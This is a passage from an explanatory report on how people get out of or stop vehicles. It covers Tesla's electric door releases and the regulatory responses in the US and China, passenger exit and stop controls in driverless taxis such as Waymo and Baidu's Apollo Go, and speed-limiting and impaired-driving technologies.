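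The agency focused on the outside handles because it believed the inside always had a manual release. That may be true for drivers, but the agency's later document on the 2022 Model 3 shows that not every seat in every Tesla has one.

A car door needs a good release on the outside, since a driver may be unconscious after a crash, and on the inside, since the driver may be alone on an empty road. Rescuers can often break a window, but many newer cars have laminated side glass, which holds together when hit. Firefighters complain that they lose time working out how to get in because door designs vary so much, according to CarPro's *U.S. Rep. Proposes New Law for Car Door Handles*.

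An outside release is harder to design than an inside one, because an outside release that always worked would let in thieves and attackers as well as firefighters. Many cars unlock themselves when they detect a crash, but this requires power at that moment, and the outside handle must then work without power. An inside release can be much simpler because it doesn't need to restrict who uses it, except for small children.

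### At least 15 deaths

The best-known death count in this debate comes from Bloomberg News, which in December 2025 reported at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents where a Tesla crashed and caught fire and occupants or rescuers could not open its doors. *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules* (2026), a later Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, cites this count.

Bloomberg's reporters searched for incidents that fitted this description and probably missed some. When everyone in a burnt-out car is dead and no witness was nearby, it can be impossible to tell whether anyone tried the doors.

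It is harder to say how many of the 15 would have lived if the doors had worked. A crash violent enough to cut the power can also bend the frame and jam a door with an ordinary handle. Some occupants may have been unconscious or fatally injured before the fire reached them. The count also combines people who couldn't get out with people whom rescuers couldn't reach, so it can't show whether a better inside lever or a better outside handle would have saved more of them. People burn to death in cars with mechanical handles too, and because the count covers only Teslas, it can't show how much electric latches add to the risk.

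The doors clearly mattered in some cases, though. Bloomberg found several crashes in which people survived the impact but could not get out, and then died or were seriously injured in the fire. They would probably have avoided death or serious injury if the doors had opened.

Politicians have claimed more than the evidence shows. *Rep. Kelly's SAFE Exit Act passes committee* (2026), a press release from the office of Rep. Robin Kelly, says that at least 15 people died in a Tesla "due to its doors not opening after crashing". Bloomberg counted deaths in crashes where the doors could not be opened, which does not establish that the doors caused the deaths. A mechanical release is justified even without the stronger claim, because a lever is cheap and even two or three preventable deaths by fire would be a good reason to fit one that people can find.

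### Why carmakers chose electric doors

Carmakers adopted flush, powered handles for aerodynamic and aesthetic reasons, according to NPR. A handle that lies level with the door disturbs the air less, which slightly extends an electric car's range. Electric latches also allow for frameless windows, according to Electrek. A frameless window seals directly against the car's body, so the glass has to drop a little before the door opens. With an electric latch, the car can easily lower the glass before releasing the door. This may be why Tesla discourages owners from using the manual release lever while the car has power.

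These are reasonable grounds for an electric latch, but poor grounds for hiding or omitting the release inside the car, where it doesn't affect airflow. Coupés have combined frameless windows with ordinary inside handles for decades. Bloomberg also reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, insisted on electric doors even after people inside the company raised possible safety concerns.

Tesla popularised electronic door handles, but NPR, drawing on Consumer Reports, lists Audi, BMW, Chevrolet, Ford, Lexus and Volvo among the makers that also use some form of them on some models. Ford and Fisker have recalled vehicles in the United States over such handles. Carscoops points out that some makers hide their manual releases under trim panels or barely label them, and argues that critics should target the technology rather than individual brands.

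Several carmakers are changing their doors. Tesla's chief designer told Bloomberg in September 2025 that the company was working on a new handle. Begeek's *Tesla pousse les autorités américaines à revoir les règles* (2026) reports that Tesla and Rivian, another American electric carmaker, have begun to revise their handles and manual releases. Ford changed the handles of its electric Mach-E for the 2026 model year, according to Carscoops.

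The most sensible redesign is probably a single inside handle that signals the electric latch when pulled lightly and moves the latch by cable when pulled harder or a second time. Some cars already work roughly like this. A frightened person tends to repeat whatever has always opened the door, only harder, and with this handle that would work the cable. They would have to stop and look for a separate lever, even a labeled one.

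### One petition denied, another granted

Two members of the public petitioned NHTSA in November 2025, and the agency answered both in July 2026.

Clouse asked for a defect investigation, which can end in a recall that would make Tesla fix cars already on the road. Clouse argued that the Model 3's door release was hidden and unlabelled and therefore broke Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 206, the American standard for door locks and latches.

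NHTSA refused. Standard 206 exists mainly to keep doors shut in a crash, so that people aren't thrown out. It sets no requirements for where an emergency release goes or how it is labelled, so Tesla could not have violated it on either point. The agency also found only one complaint about the release among roughly 179,000 cars of that model year, and it concerned Clouse's car.

The agency had some reason to be cautious, since one complaint is thin evidence for a defect, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of whether people can find the lever. A complaint would come only from someone who had lost power while inside, failed to find the lever, survived and then written to the government. According to NHTSA's *Denial of a petition to open a defect investigation*, the agency reviewed complaints from the petitioner, complaints in its own databases and other information it already had.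 It could have learned more from a simple trial, timing how long people who had never been in a Model 3 took to get out of one with the power off, much as government researchers did with children and refrigerator latches in 1956.

The agency accepted in its summary that a concealed or hard-to-find release could trap someone in a burning car and lead to severe injury or death. It concluded that a new rule would address this danger better than an investigation of one model.

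The other petition, from an engineer in Silicon Valley, asked for such a rule. It called for "a robust and obvious door egress system in all motor vehicles", with manual releases that work even when a car's electrical system has failed completely. The rule would apply to cars sold from 1 January 2030. NHTSA granted the petition, but this only commits it to gathering evidence and public comments. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the grant was "not a decision by NHTSA to issue a new safety standard".

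A rule covering all makers makes more sense than a case against one, since so many use similar doors. But safety standards generally apply to new vehicles, so the refusal leaves Clouse's model as it is. Michael Brooks, who runs the campaign group Center for Auto Safety, expects no compliance date before 2030 even if the work goes quickly. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety noted that the rule wasn't on the agency's 2026 agenda and that other vehicle rules have taken up to 15 years. The rule on boot releases took 17 years, counted from the petition that the agency initially rejected.

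### The SAFE Exit Act

Congress could set the agency a deadline. In January 2026 Robin Kelly, a Democratic representative from Illinois, introduced a bill to do this, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SAFE Exit Act of 2026* (2026). A subcommittee approved it on 10 February. Gus Bilirakis, a representative from Florida, supported the bill's aim but wanted safety experts to do research and set flexible standards, according to Transport Topics' *House Panel Advances Bill on Electric Car Door Safety*.

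On 21 May the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 48 to 1 to pass a version of the bill as part of a larger vehicle safety package, according to *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee Passes Motor Vehicle Modernization Act* (2026), from ASA, a trade association for car repairers. The door section in the text put before the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), was much weaker than Kelly's original. China had already issued its own standard, which requires more than either version.

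| | Kelly's bill, January 2026 | Committee text, May 2026 | China's GB 48001-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release inside | On each door, easy to find and intuitive to use | On each door next to a seat, "readily accessible" | On each door, clearly visible, unobstructed and within a set reach |
| Label | Required | Not mentioned | Permanent marking and instructions, with minimum sizes |
| Way in for rescuers | Required, by a method left to the regulator | Not mentioned | Mechanical release on the outside of each side door |
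| Time allowed | Two years to write the rule, then up to two to comply | Three years to write the rule, then up to three to comply | In stages from January 2027 to January 2029 |

The committee text would still help people in the back of a car like the 2022 Model 3, because it covers every door beside a seat, but it would not help the parents locked out of their Model Ys. The committee's phrase "readily accessible" is also vaguer than the original bill's "easy-to-find", since a lever can be within easy reach of someone who doesn't know it is there. Kelly's press release still described the releases as "easy-to-find" after the vote. NHTSA could add labels and outside access to the rule, but the text would not require it to.

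Neither version of the bill mentions child locks, so the agency would also have to decide whether the new rear release should work while a child lock is on.

The bill has since stalled for reasons unrelated to doors. Consumer Reports (2026), which campaigned for it, expected the House to merge the safety package into a five-year transport funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. It urged Congress to pass the safety provisions separately if disputes about money delayed the rest. Davis (2026) reports in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House never debated or voted on the funding bill, and that by early November the House had fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress. Davis writes for a transport campaign group that opposes the funding bill, but the House's schedule is not disputed.

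Congress also has to renew the existing transport programmes by 11 December, a deadline already postponed once (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). It could do so with another short extension that leaves out the door provision. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would then have to reintroduce the provision. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House transport committee, wants to use the funding bill as the starting point for negotiations in 2027, which may give the door provision another chance. If Congress passed the committee's wording early that year and everyone used all the time allowed, the last carmakers would comply in early 2033.

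### China's standard and recall

China approved GB 48001-2026, its mandatory standard for car door handles, on 28 January 2026. Concern in China had grown after a 2025 crash in which the doors of a Xiaomi electric car would not open and the driver died inside. *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard* (Li, 2026) reports that the industry ministry wants people to be able to unlock and open the doors by hand after a power failure, a severe collision or a battery fire.

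Headlines often describe the standard as a ban on hidden handles. Its central requirement is that every door except the tailgate must open mechanically from inside and outside. Electric latches remain legal as long as there is a mechanical way to work them too. Monika (2026), in *China issues mandatory safety standard for automotive door handles*, sets out the details:

- Each door needs at least one mechanical release inside that works independently. The occupant must be able to see and reach it, which would rule out a cable behind a speaker cover.
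- The outside handle must sit within a set zone and leave enough space for a hand. This is the requirement that makes a completely flush handle difficult.
- On a car with electric locks, the mechanical handle must still open the door without tools after testing.
- An outside handle must withstand a pull of at least 500 newtons (112 pounds) without breaking or coming off. The figure is 200 newtons for an ordinary inside handle and 50 for an electric button.

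The forces in the last item measure the handle's strength, not how hard a person must pull to open the door. Handle strength matters because rescuers are likely to pull with all their weight, and a mechanical release is useless if the handle comes off, as happened at the Tokyo sauna.

Models that apply for approval from 1 January 2027 must meet all of the standard's requirements except the one for hand space, which applies to them from 1 January 2028. Models that already have approval must comply in full by 1 January 2029. More than 40 Chinese carmakers, suppliers and testing organisations helped to draft the standard over nearly a year, which may explain why designs already on sale have the latest deadline.

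The dates apply to cars not yet built, but China has also acted on cars already on the road. On 21 August 2026 Tesla announced a recall over doors that may be difficult to open after a crash, which Sinkewicz's *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors* (2026) calls the largest car recall in China's history. The Chinese regulator's figure is 2,975,910 vehicles, of which almost two-thirds are Model Ys built in China and most of the rest are Model 3s, according to Wiredesk's *US safety regulators probe Tesla Model Y door handle entrapment reports* (2026). The Chinese makers XPeng, Xiaomi and Leapmotor are also recalling cars.

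The recall figure is the number of cars with a suspect design, and it doesn't mean that millions of doors have failed. The American and Chinese regulators treated a similar risk very differently. A month before the recall, NHTSA had declined to investigate the Model 3's emergency release, mainly because the US had no rule on where the release had to be. The Chinese recall began before China's own rule on the release's location had taken effect.

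## Leaving or stopping a driverless taxi

A passenger who wants to leave an ordinary taxi tells the driver, who normally pulls over within a street or two. Passengers in a driverless taxi have no driver to tell and no brake. Even if the door has a good mechanical release, they can't get out safely until the software has stopped the car, so to leave they need a way to make it stop.

### Asking the car to stop

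Waymo, the leading driverless taxi operator in the United States, lets riders end a trip early by tapping "Pull over" on the car's screen or in the phone app. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's regulator that includes its passenger safety plan, the car confirms the request aloud and on the screen, then looks for a safe spot. The rider can still cancel the request. According to Waymo's help page *In-car features*, support staff may call in to check that everything is all right.

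Tapping "Pull over" in a Waymo requests a stop, and the software chooses where to make it based on the safety of the rider and other road users, parking law, the quality of the ride and effects such as congestion. Waymo gives no limit on how long this may take, so a rider who is about to be sick could be driven past several usable gaps because parking there is illegal.

Some delay is reasonable, because stopping immediately in a fast lane could kill the passenger. But Waymo's button has much lower priority than a factory emergency stop. The car weighs the same safety, legal and convenience factors whether it is making a routine drop-off or stopping after a fault. It would be better to have a separate urgent stop that halts the car at the first place where the risk of a collision is low, even if it blocks a driveway. Waymo's closest equivalent is an on-screen prompt for reporting an urgent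 need, which alerts its staff.

MOIA, a Volkswagen company, is testing self-driving vehicles in Germany with safety drivers still on board. MOIA's *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* describes two buttons above the passenger's seat, one with a phone icon for urgent questions and a red one for emergencies.

| What the passenger does | Waymo | MOIA |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to stop | The car looks for a safe spot and pulls over, with no stated time limit | The red SOS/Stop button connects the passenger to the control centre. MOIA doesn't say whether it also stops the vehicle |
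| Calls for help | A button on the screen opens a voice link. Staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds | The phone button opens a voice link to the control centre |
| Opens a door after the car has stopped | The car warns of approaching cyclists and other traffic | Not described |
| Opens a door while the car is moving | Not described | Not described |

When a passenger presses the red "Stop" button, MOIA promises only that the control centre will respond at once and that the safety driver will help. Most people would expect the button to stop the vehicle. MOIA also warns that misuse may get a passenger excluded from the test, which could make a nervous person hesitate to press it. Both problems will become important once there is no safety driver to brake.

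Passengers sometimes want the car to keep moving, as when people outside threaten them or block the car, which riders have reported. According to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo advises passengers to call 911 through the app, speak to support or choose a new destination. A human driver might reverse away from trouble, but Waymo warns that its car may stay where it is until the police arrive. The passenger then needs to keep other people out, and can lock the doors with a button on the screen.

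### Opening the door

Neither company's guidance covers a passenger who pulls the handle while the car is moving. This gap is surprising because a frightened passenger may well try it, and Britain's rail regulator plans for the same behaviour on unattended trains.

A rider can keep a stopped Waymo from driving off, without asking anyone, by leaving a door open. The car "will not move an inch" unless every door is fully closed, according to InsideEVs. This interlock also protects people who are getting in or out. 9to5Google (2019) describes a Waymo training video that told emergency crews to keep at least one door open so that the car would not drive itself away.

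A careless passenger can strand a driverless taxi by leaving a door ajar. *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving* (Min, 2026) reports that Waymo pays gig workers to close the doors. InsideEVs puts the rate in Los Angeles at $20 to $24 per door. That seems a modest price for letting passengers keep a car from moving by opening a door, without software first having to determine that they are in danger.

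Passengers don't always know that they can open the door. In Austin, Texas, a group of riders whose car had stopped beside a busy highway argued with a support agent through the car's speakers. One of them later complained that the car "would not let us out", according to Futurism's *Pump the Brakes*. Video from inside the car shows an on-screen instruction to exit while a voice repeatedly announces an approaching vehicle. The agent told the riders that support staff could not move the car.

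InsideEVs' *'Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone 'Trapped' Inside a Waymo* reports one rider's claim that the doors opened only after she threatened to criticise Waymo on social media. Waymo denied this, saying that the riders had pressed "Pull over", that the car had stopped on a 30 mph (48 km/h) road with a pavement, and that they could have got out at any time. It also said that its staff had not unlocked anything remotely.

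Both sides may be right about the doors, because a car that tells people to leave while warning them about traffic gives them little reason to try the handle firmly. Waymo could reduce the confusion by stating plainly on the screen that the door is unlocked and which side is safer.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

When Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, broke down across Wuhan, in central China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, the car doors worked but passengers could not safely leave. At 8:57 pm, police began to receive reports of cars blocking the road, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) that at least 100 cars had stopped.

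The fullest account from a passenger comes from Lu Guanggu, interviewed in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). Lu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, but the app still showed the trip as under way. Lu tried customer service repeatedly and got no answer. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car gave the cause as a "network issue".

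The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. The journey, which usually takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Baidu offered Lu a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each (about $3).

Press accounts differ on whether passengers could get out. The traffic officer said the doors opened, but some people were afraid to step into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media and *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) described passengers as trapped for nearly two hours. "Trapped" need not mean that the doors were locked. Lu's experience fits both descriptions, since the door worked but Lu stayed inside because of the passing traffic.

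Staying inside was dangerous too. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stationary taxis. Lu had to choose between sitting in a car that might be hit and walking along an elevated road, and could not reach anyone at Baidu for advice.

Police suspected a "system failure" and were still investigating when these reports appeared, and Baidu had not explained what went wrong. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought the link between the cars and Baidu's central systems had probably broken down, and that a fault in the driving software itself was less likely because so many cars stopped at once. If Zhu is right, a single failure, known as a common-cause failure, both stopped the cars and hampered the remote staff who were meant to get them moving again.

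A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide. Gioino reports that companies could not add cars, begin new tests or expand to more cities. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* adds that the companies began their own reviews and that their share prices fell. The suspension limited how many more people a similar fault could strand, but it did not give passengers in existing cars a new way to stop or get out.

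### A stopped car in a live lane

A driverless vehicle is supposed to stop if it cannot safely continue. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition. California defines it, in wording that Waymo quotes in its safety plan, as "a low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle enters when, for example, its driving system fails.

"Minimal" here means the lowest risk that the vehicle can achieve at that moment, which may still be high. If the Wuhan cars stopped because they had lost their connection, they may have done what their designers intended. Stopping in the lane may well have seemed safer than driving on without a link to the control centre, but it left Lu with nowhere to go.

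A human driver with a failing engine would usually try to reach the side of the road, and Zhu said that the taxis should ideally have done the same. Pulling over is usually right, but the car has to be able to tell when it would do harm. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, and dragged her 20 feet (6 m).

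In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) argue that regulators have thought hard about how a car should stop but very little about what happens next. They list nearly 30 reasons a car might stop, including a lost radio connection, flash ice and the occupants' behaviour. A remote operator then has to decide whether to leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic or move it slowly to a better place. On a motorway all three can be dangerous, and the operator may have to decide quickly and with poor information.

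They worked through five of these situations in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts, drawing a tree of yes-or-no questions for each. The method can expose gaps in a plan, but it can't show how often each outcome would occur. Their proposals are nonetheless sensible:

- Regulations should specify what must happen after the stop, depending on its cause.
- Cars need backup power and communications, and should be able to check their own condition after a fault.
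- A car should perhaps not drive at all on roads where an emergency stop would leave it in an unacceptable position.

The last proposal would have helped Lu most, but it would also restrict operators most, because it could rule out elevated roads with no hard shoulder. Kröger and Brettin wrote about private cars and note that fleets add other problems, such as a shoulder with no room for several stopped vehicles. They also mention "smart" door locks as a possible improvement, without explaining how these would work. A lock that kept passengers inside when the car stopped beside fast traffic might prevent some deaths on elevated roads, but it would need an override in case the car caught fire.

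In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) look mainly at the harm that stopped vehicles do to other people. They collected 11 reports, ten about driverless cars and one about a delivery robot. In one, a car blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin. In another, about ten taxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. They chose the cases to illustrate a problem and do not claim the list is complete, so it can't be used to estimate how common such stops are.

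One proposed remedy is a car that can recognise a police officer's gestures, understand spoken commands and accept guidance from remote staff, who might even drive it. The proposal cites a gesture-recognition system that was right almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds in controlled conditions, but smoke or rain could make it perform much worse.

This would help a police officer more than a passenger. Tandon and colleagues want the car to check that a command such as "pull over here" is feasible, lawful and safe before it obeys, so the software could still reject the command. That is a fair precaution against a drunk passenger who demands a stop on a level crossing. But remote driving needs the connection that probably failed in Wuhan, and a voice command doesn't help if the car can't move.

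Neither paper proposes much of a way for passengers to get out of a car that is stuck in traffic. Railways protect people who get onto the track by halting other trains. Nobody can halt every car on a ring road at once, but if the passengers' location is known, police can close a lane and overhead signs can slow traffic. An operator that loses contact with its cars should therefore give the police their last known positions immediately.

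### What remote staff can do

Usually nobody in a control room can take over the car, though many passengers probably assume someone can. Waymo's remote assistance staff respond to requests from the software and suggest what the car might do, such as take a particular way around an obstruction, but the car continues to drive itself. In its January 2026 plan, Waymo described a narrow exception in which a separate response team could move a car remotely at very low speed over a very short distance, for instance from a freeway lane onto the shoulder.

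Rider support is another separate team, which is why the agent in Austin could hear the passengers but had no way to move the car.

In December 2024, a Waymo taking the technology entrepreneur Mike Johns from Scottsdale, Arizona, to the airport began circling a car park. Johns filmed his call to support, in which he asked whether somebody had hacked the car while the agent tried to fix the problem. Waymo later said that the loops had added about five minutes to the trip and that a software update had fixed the fault.

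The incident was minor, and Johns reportedly still caught his flight. But a car that circles slowly and hits nothing may never detect a reason to stop, so only the passenger knows that something is wrong. The passenger then needs a stop control that works even when the software has detected no problem.

Remote help also runs short when many people need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. By about 5 pm, staff could not keep up with the requests, and some cars sat waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

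Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that, in the 11 hours from noon, 829 of its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the traffic lights being out.

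The regulator had also asked whether anyone was inside the stopped cars and how they got out. Waymo did not say how many people were inside. It said that when a car can't proceed, it tells riders to stay in their seats with their belts on, but that they "can exercise their judgment to leave". This policy is reasonable for a city street, and clearer than anything the passengers in Wuhan seem to have heard. It would be better if the screen also helped riders decide, for example by showing which side of the car the traffic was on.

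Waymo says it has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These changes should reduce the queue in the next blackout, but they wouldn't help if the cars lost contact with the staff altogether.

### Waking sleepers and reaching the injured

A passenger who has fallen asleep or collapsed can't press a button, so someone outside has to get in. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles on a six-minute ride home. A remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Nearly an hour after the trip had ended, firefighters opened the door and asked whether he was all right.

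Emergency services in Austin counted 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3% ended with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 in 2025, though San Francisco would not release a figure. The calls take up a lot of time because dispatchers in Austin have to treat a silent passenger as a possible heart attack if the remote assistant can't tell whether the person is breathing.

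A human taxi driver would shake the passenger's shoulder. Companies could send their own staff first when a camera shows normal breathing, and an ambulance when it doesn't. But the 3% are a good reason not to wait too long. A louder alarm inside the car would also be cheap to try.

Rescuers have several ways to deal with a Waymo, most of which go through the company:

- A code on the window connects them to a hotline.
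- The car can unlock its doors and lower its windows so that Waymo's staff can talk to officers, as the Culver City Police Department (2024) told its own.
- Police can drive the car by hand once a Waymo agent has authorised the switch to manual mode.

Requiring authorisation keeps thieves from driving off in the cars. It also means a police officer must phone for authorisation before overriding one, much like the station assistant at Clapham Common who waited for permission to open the train doors. An ambulance crew stuck behind a stalled taxi may not have time to wait for that call.

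Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) covers how to disconnect the batteries and where not to cut. It applies only to the Jaguar I-PACE, and Waymo has a separate protocol for its newer vehicle, the Ojai. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants a single procedure for stopping any company's car, opening its doors and contacting the company's staff. He told Bloomberg that firefighters with four minutes to reach an emergency are not going to look up which model a car is.

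City officials also object to emergency crews doing the companies' work. Waymo knew of only two cars that crews had moved by hand during the San Francisco blackout, but Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said at a hearing in March 2026 that crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. In July NHTSA wrote to the companies about vehicles that obstructed ambulances and drove through emergency scenes. It asked them to find solutions and promised meetings, but its letter set no common standard for opening the doors.

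### What the rules require

The European Union has the most specific rules for passengers. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires that occupants be able to request a stop and to leave once the vehicle is stationary. Where the manufacturer relies on a remote operator, occupants must be able to call the operator, who must be able to open powered doors remotely. Kröger and Brettin note that the operator also needs a camera view of the cabin and the surroundings. After a minimal risk stop, the vehicle may move again only when its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

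The European regulation gives passengers only a right to ask the software to stop, and it sets no time limit in seconds. National laws fill some gaps. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the remote supervisor to contact the occupants without delay when a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition. Lu needed that contact during the first half-hour. According to Kröger and Brettin, Swiss rules allow only a driver who is physically present to move a car that can't leave its stopping place by itself. This avoids the risks of remote driving, but passengers may wait longer.

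California mostly asks companies to write their own rules. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists what a passenger safety plan must explain, including how customers can safely enter and exit, how they can contact the company during a ride and get a "timely and complete response", and how all of this will work for disabled passengers. The regulator doesn't define "timely", whereas North American lifts have a 45-second rule for unanswered calls.

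The commission approved Waymo's latest plan on 14 August 2026, after asking for more detail on how the company protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's public transport agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, and cited the San Francisco blackout. The commission's staff ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars are safe on the road. This split could easily leave neither agency responsible for a passenger stuck in a live lane, because the danger comes from both the service and the road.

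California's rules are more specific about rescuers. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and to fit driverless cars with a two-way voice link that people outside can use. Rescuers should be able to reach the company faster, but they still need its cooperation.

China's transport ministry issued national guidelines in December 2023 that let driverless taxis rely on remote safety staff, provided there is at least one person for every three cars. That ratio is generous on an ordinary day, but in an outage that stops 100 cars, each person could have three stranded vehicles to deal with at once, and may be unable to help any of them if the connection is down. China's new door-handle standard would not have helped Lu either, because Lu's door already worked.

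The European Union, Japan and many other countries apply United Nations vehicle rules. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways with a driver ready to take over. That driver can override the system by steering or braking, but this doesn't help a passenger in the back of a taxi with no driver. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation that also covers vehicles with no driver. It relies heavily on a safety case, which is the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Passengers will be less well protected if regulators let manufacturers assume in the safety case that the danger is over once the car has stopped.

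## Cars that limit or refuse the driver

A passenger in a driverless taxi can only request a stop, but a driver can steer, brake and drive away. Legislators now want cars to limit that control, because speeding and drunk drivers kill other people. But the car may also be the driver's only way to escape a fire or an attacker.

EU rules require new cars to detect the speed limit and discourage drivers from breaking it, but drivers can always overrule the car. A 2021 US law calls for cars that detect a drunk driver and prevent or limit driving, and it doesn't mention an override.

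### How speed assistance works

The EU has required intelligent speed assistance in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical rules.

The car finds the speed limit by using a camera to read road signs, an electronic map, or both. It must recognise a clearly visible numerical sign within two seconds of passing it. If the car can't determine the limit, it must notify the driver, and any guess it displays must have a question mark beside it.

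When the driver exceeds the limit, the car responds in one of four ways, which the manufacturer chooses:

| Response | When it starts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then a sound | The light within 1.5 seconds. The sound after 6 seconds just over the limit, or 3 seconds at 30% over | The sound stops after 5 seconds at most |
| Flashing light, then a vibrating or stiffer accelerator | As above | The pedal returns to normal after 12 seconds at most |
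| Stiffer accelerator alone | Within 1.5 seconds | The pedal returns to normal after 20 seconds at most |
| Less engine power and, in cars and vans, possibly gentle braking | Within 1.5 seconds | The driver presses the accelerator harder, or the car slows to the limit |

The last response is the only one that takes control of speed away from the driver, and its override is well designed. Manufacturers may not require the driver to push the pedal to the floor to override it, unless the driver has chosen that setting. After an override, the car stops intervening until it has slowed to the limit, the limit drops, or the driver has released the pedal for more than six seconds. *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, by the British motoring organisation RAC, lists getting past a hazard in the road as a reason to use the override. A frightened driver would probably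 press the pedal harder even without having read the manual.

Drivers can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on when they next start the car. The preamble to the main EU law, which Lexaris reproduces, justifies the off switch by pointing to false warnings and to unsuitable responses in bad weather or where road markings conflict. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, wanted switching off to take several steps so that drivers would see how it differed from a brief override.

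### Accuracy, use and speed

To pass the EU's road test, a car must identify the correct speed limit for 90% of the distance driven, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. Measuring by distance can hide many mistakes. If a car travels 20 miles on a motorway and then half a mile on a village street, and misses the village limit, it is right for almost 98% of the distance but wrong about one of the two limits, and pedestrians are much more likely to be in the village.

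Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, instead checked three cars at each change of speed limit. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, an MG ZS identified the limit correctly for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes. The best car, a BMW i5, scored 98.4% and 90.3%. All three sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5 and 100 mph. Britain hasn't adopted the EU rules, according to the consumer group Which?, but most cars there use software designed for both markets.

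Three cars are a small sample, but the errors are a strong argument for the override. A driver who could not override a 5 mph limit on a motorway would be in serious danger. Accuracy may also decline with age, since manufacturers must keep the system reliable for 14 years but need only provide free map updates for seven.

Drivers' tolerance of these systems seems to depend on the type of feedback. A survey by the carmakers' association ACEA, cited by ETSC, found that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off a system that made sounds. The EU still allowed audible systems, after what ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance set for launch on all new EU vehicle types* calls "strong and sustained industry pressure".

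Actual use looks less bleak, at least among truck drivers. In a German survey of more than 500 of them, 16% said they turned speed assistance off, compared with 56% for lane keeping, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). These drivers were describing their own habits in work vehicles, so private motorists may well behave differently. The EU told manufacturers to report every six months, for two years from July 2024, how often drivers switch off or override speed assistance. Those figures should be much better evidence than either survey.

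The evidence on speed is encouraging but comes from companies that chose the technology. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, studied 13 commercial fleets with systems that limit speed. Most of the fleets reported that the systems could meaningfully reduce speeding. However, an employer can discipline a driver who keeps overriding the system, and no one does this to private motorists. ETSC estimates that systems that cut engine power could reduce road deaths by 20%, but this would require most drivers to leave them on.

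### The American law on impaired drivers

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act requires NHTSA to write a standard for "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles. The technology can monitor how a person drives, detect whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects impairment, it must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation".

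It must also work passively, without the driver having to do anything. Many convicted drunk drivers already have an ignition interlock, which won't let the car start until they blow into a tube and pass. Interlocks have blocked more than 5.7 million attempts to drive since 2006, according to *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) by Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the law's main champion. That figure counts attempts, so one person could account for several in an evening.

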